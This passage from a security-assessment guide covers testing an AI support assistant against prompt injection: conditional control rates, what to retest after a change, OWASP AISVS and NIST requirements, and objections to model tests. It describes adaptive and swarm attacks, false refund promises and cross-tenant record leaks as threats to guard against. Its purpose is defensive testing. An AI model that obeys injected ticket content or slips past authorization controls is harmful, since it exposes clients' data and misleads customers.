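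The maker can estimate the right conditional rate by saving the calls that the model proposes under attack and sending those calls to the control. If the control admits 1 of 20, the estimate is again 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The test should also let the attacker see the denials and try again, as a real attacker might.

None of this is necessary if one factor is zero for every possible call, no matter how the other stages depend on each other. For Birch's records, the maker should try to establish that one factor is always zero instead of multiplying several small rates.

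### What to retest after a change

A claim about release 4.2 does not automatically apply to release 4.3. The maker can limit retesting by checking which evidence a change affects.

| Change | Control tests | Adversarial model tests | Integrated environment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, or the provider's routing | Scripted calls, if the format of tool calls changes | All, including adaptive attacks | Live attacks |
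| Tool | Its permitted and forbidden calls, and its credentials | Attacks through its output and description | Every path that uses it |
| Search index | Tenant canaries, labels, caches and deletion | Attacks through any new source | Upload through to displayed answer |
| Permission or role | Every call it affects | New goals for any harmful call it now permits | Scripted attacks |
| Network rule or allowlist | Every outbound route | None | Displayed answers, with the outside listener |

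Changing the prompt or a filter requires the same model tests as switching to a new model. Claims about prompt injection also need an expiry date, because attackers can improve even if the product stays the same.

The provider may change the model without telling the maker. *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a pre-release chapter of OWASP's verification standard for AI, requires a new security evaluation before a high-risk workflow continues with a changed provider model, version or routing. Logs must also record the exact model identifier the provider returned, or state that it returned none. At the strictest level, the application must stop or obtain explicit approval if the provider does not disclose enough to identify the model.

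### What assessors ask for

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* comes closest to a checklist for this kind of product. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including ones on access control, vector databases, agents and MCP. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that face customers or handle personal data, and Level 3 is for high-value targets and critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems, which would include the support assistant.

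Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists some of the final requirements: human approval for high-impact actions, tool isolation, runtime authorization and validation of access tokens on every MCP request. A pre-release version of the agents chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires application code or a policy engine, "never" the model, to make every access decision. When an agent acts for a user, the policy engine must check the agent's and the user's permissions separately and deny the call if either is insufficient. The chapter also treats the mechanism that waits for approval, the policy on who may approve, and the approval log as controls that "require separate evidence".

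Assessors should cite the version of each requirement. In the pre-release chapter, C9.4.3 concerned audit logs that reveal tampering, but in version 1.0 it concerns the regular replacement of agents' credentials.

AISVS does not explain how to combine results. OWASP describes it as a list of technical controls and leaves risk assessment methods to other frameworks. The pre-release chapter on model changes requires safety evaluations with "defined pass/fail thresholds" but does not set them. Two products could therefore meet the same requirement with very different attack success rates.

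OWASP's documents differ on what counts as a pass. AISVS phrases each requirement as something to verify, which suggests a yes-or-no answer. The AI Exchange guidance asks for rates and judges an attack by its likelihood and the severity of its harm. Under this guidance, a test can pass even after a successful attack if an alert brings a fast enough response. That standard may be reasonable for a false refund promise, which staff can correct, but it would not support the claim that Birch's records never reach Alder. The guidance also warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes merely because testers seldom observed them.

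The guides also differ on adaptive attacks. *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, a pre-release chapter in a Japanese translation project, requires a set of hostile prompts on every model update at Level 1 but adaptive attacks only at Level 3. The AI Exchange includes varied attacks in its ordinary procedure for testing prompt injection. If version 1.0 kept the draft's levels, a product could reach the recommended Level 2 without being tested against adaptive attacks. That seems too lenient for an assistant that reads strangers' tickets, because many defences that held against fixed attacks later failed against adaptive ones.

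The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far published less that an assessor could check. In its January 2026 *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, NIST asked how to measure and improve the security of agents. Hansen, writing for the news site MeriTalk, reported that the request excluded chatbots and retrieval systems that do not act autonomously. The support assistant can send email, so the request would cover it. The request might not cover a version that could only search tickets, although that version could still show Birch's tickets to Alder.

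Most respondents to NIST's request for information did not want a new set of rules. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. The most common request was for additions to NIST's existing frameworks, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

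*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) provides a draft classification of attacks and mitigations, intended to inform later standards. It gives assessors a shared vocabulary but does not set a test that a system must pass. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including verifying and strengthening containment before restarting an agent after an incident. This would also be sensible after a prompt injection, but the document defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's action, which excludes successful injections.

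Other assessments look mainly at how a company manages AI. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditing model providers, auditors check for written policies, senior management approval and staff training. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers governance but not continuous validation or model versioning, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls*. These assessments can show that somebody is responsible for testing, but not that the tenant check works. Beard makes a similar point, though his employer, LRQA, sells security assessments.

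### Three objections

Model tests are useful even when the design assumes that an attacker controls the model, because that assumption is a way to test controls, and no control stops every harmful call. Some developers argue that the assumption makes model tests pointless. They are right about the claim on Birch's records, for which the table of claims marks model tests as irrelevant, but not about false refund promises. If 10,000 hostile tickets each asked for such a promise, a model that always obeyed would write 10,000 such emails, while one that obeyed 0.2% of the time would write 20. If a reviewer wrongly approved one in ten, customers would receive 1,000 false promises from the first model and 2 from the second. The maker needs the model test to know which case is closer to the truth.

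The opposite objection is that strict controls are excessive when models resist nearly all attacks. This has some merit where a control interferes with useful work. CaMeL, for example, greatly reduced the number of tasks that small models completed, and a client might reasonably accept occasional reversible mistakes to avoid that loss. But a model's resistance rate depends on the attacker, as the swarm attacks on Gemini 4 Argon showed.

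Many controls also add very little overhead, such as the permission check in Arceo and Narsing's retrieval experiment. The Asana bug showed that they are needed even when nobody attacks. AWS advises developers to authorize each tool call with an external, deterministic check before the tool runs, regardless of how the agent arrived at the call. That advice holds even for a very robust model when the call could cause irreversible harm or reach another client's data.

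The objection about cost is stronger, because a team of three people probably cannot run a swarm of attacking agents before every release. The team can first reduce what needs testing by showing answers as plain text, giving the sandbox's role no permissions, and leaving out any tool that few customers use. It can then add the direct calls and the two-tenant canary test, which need no attacking model and can run automatically after each code change.

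The team also has time for the scripted integrated runs, since the 18 combinations in the earlier example would take 36 minutes. It could then run a public list of injections to catch obvious regressions. If it doesn't run an adaptive test, it should not publish a figure for resistance to determined attackers, and it should require a person to approve any permitted email that could do serious harm.
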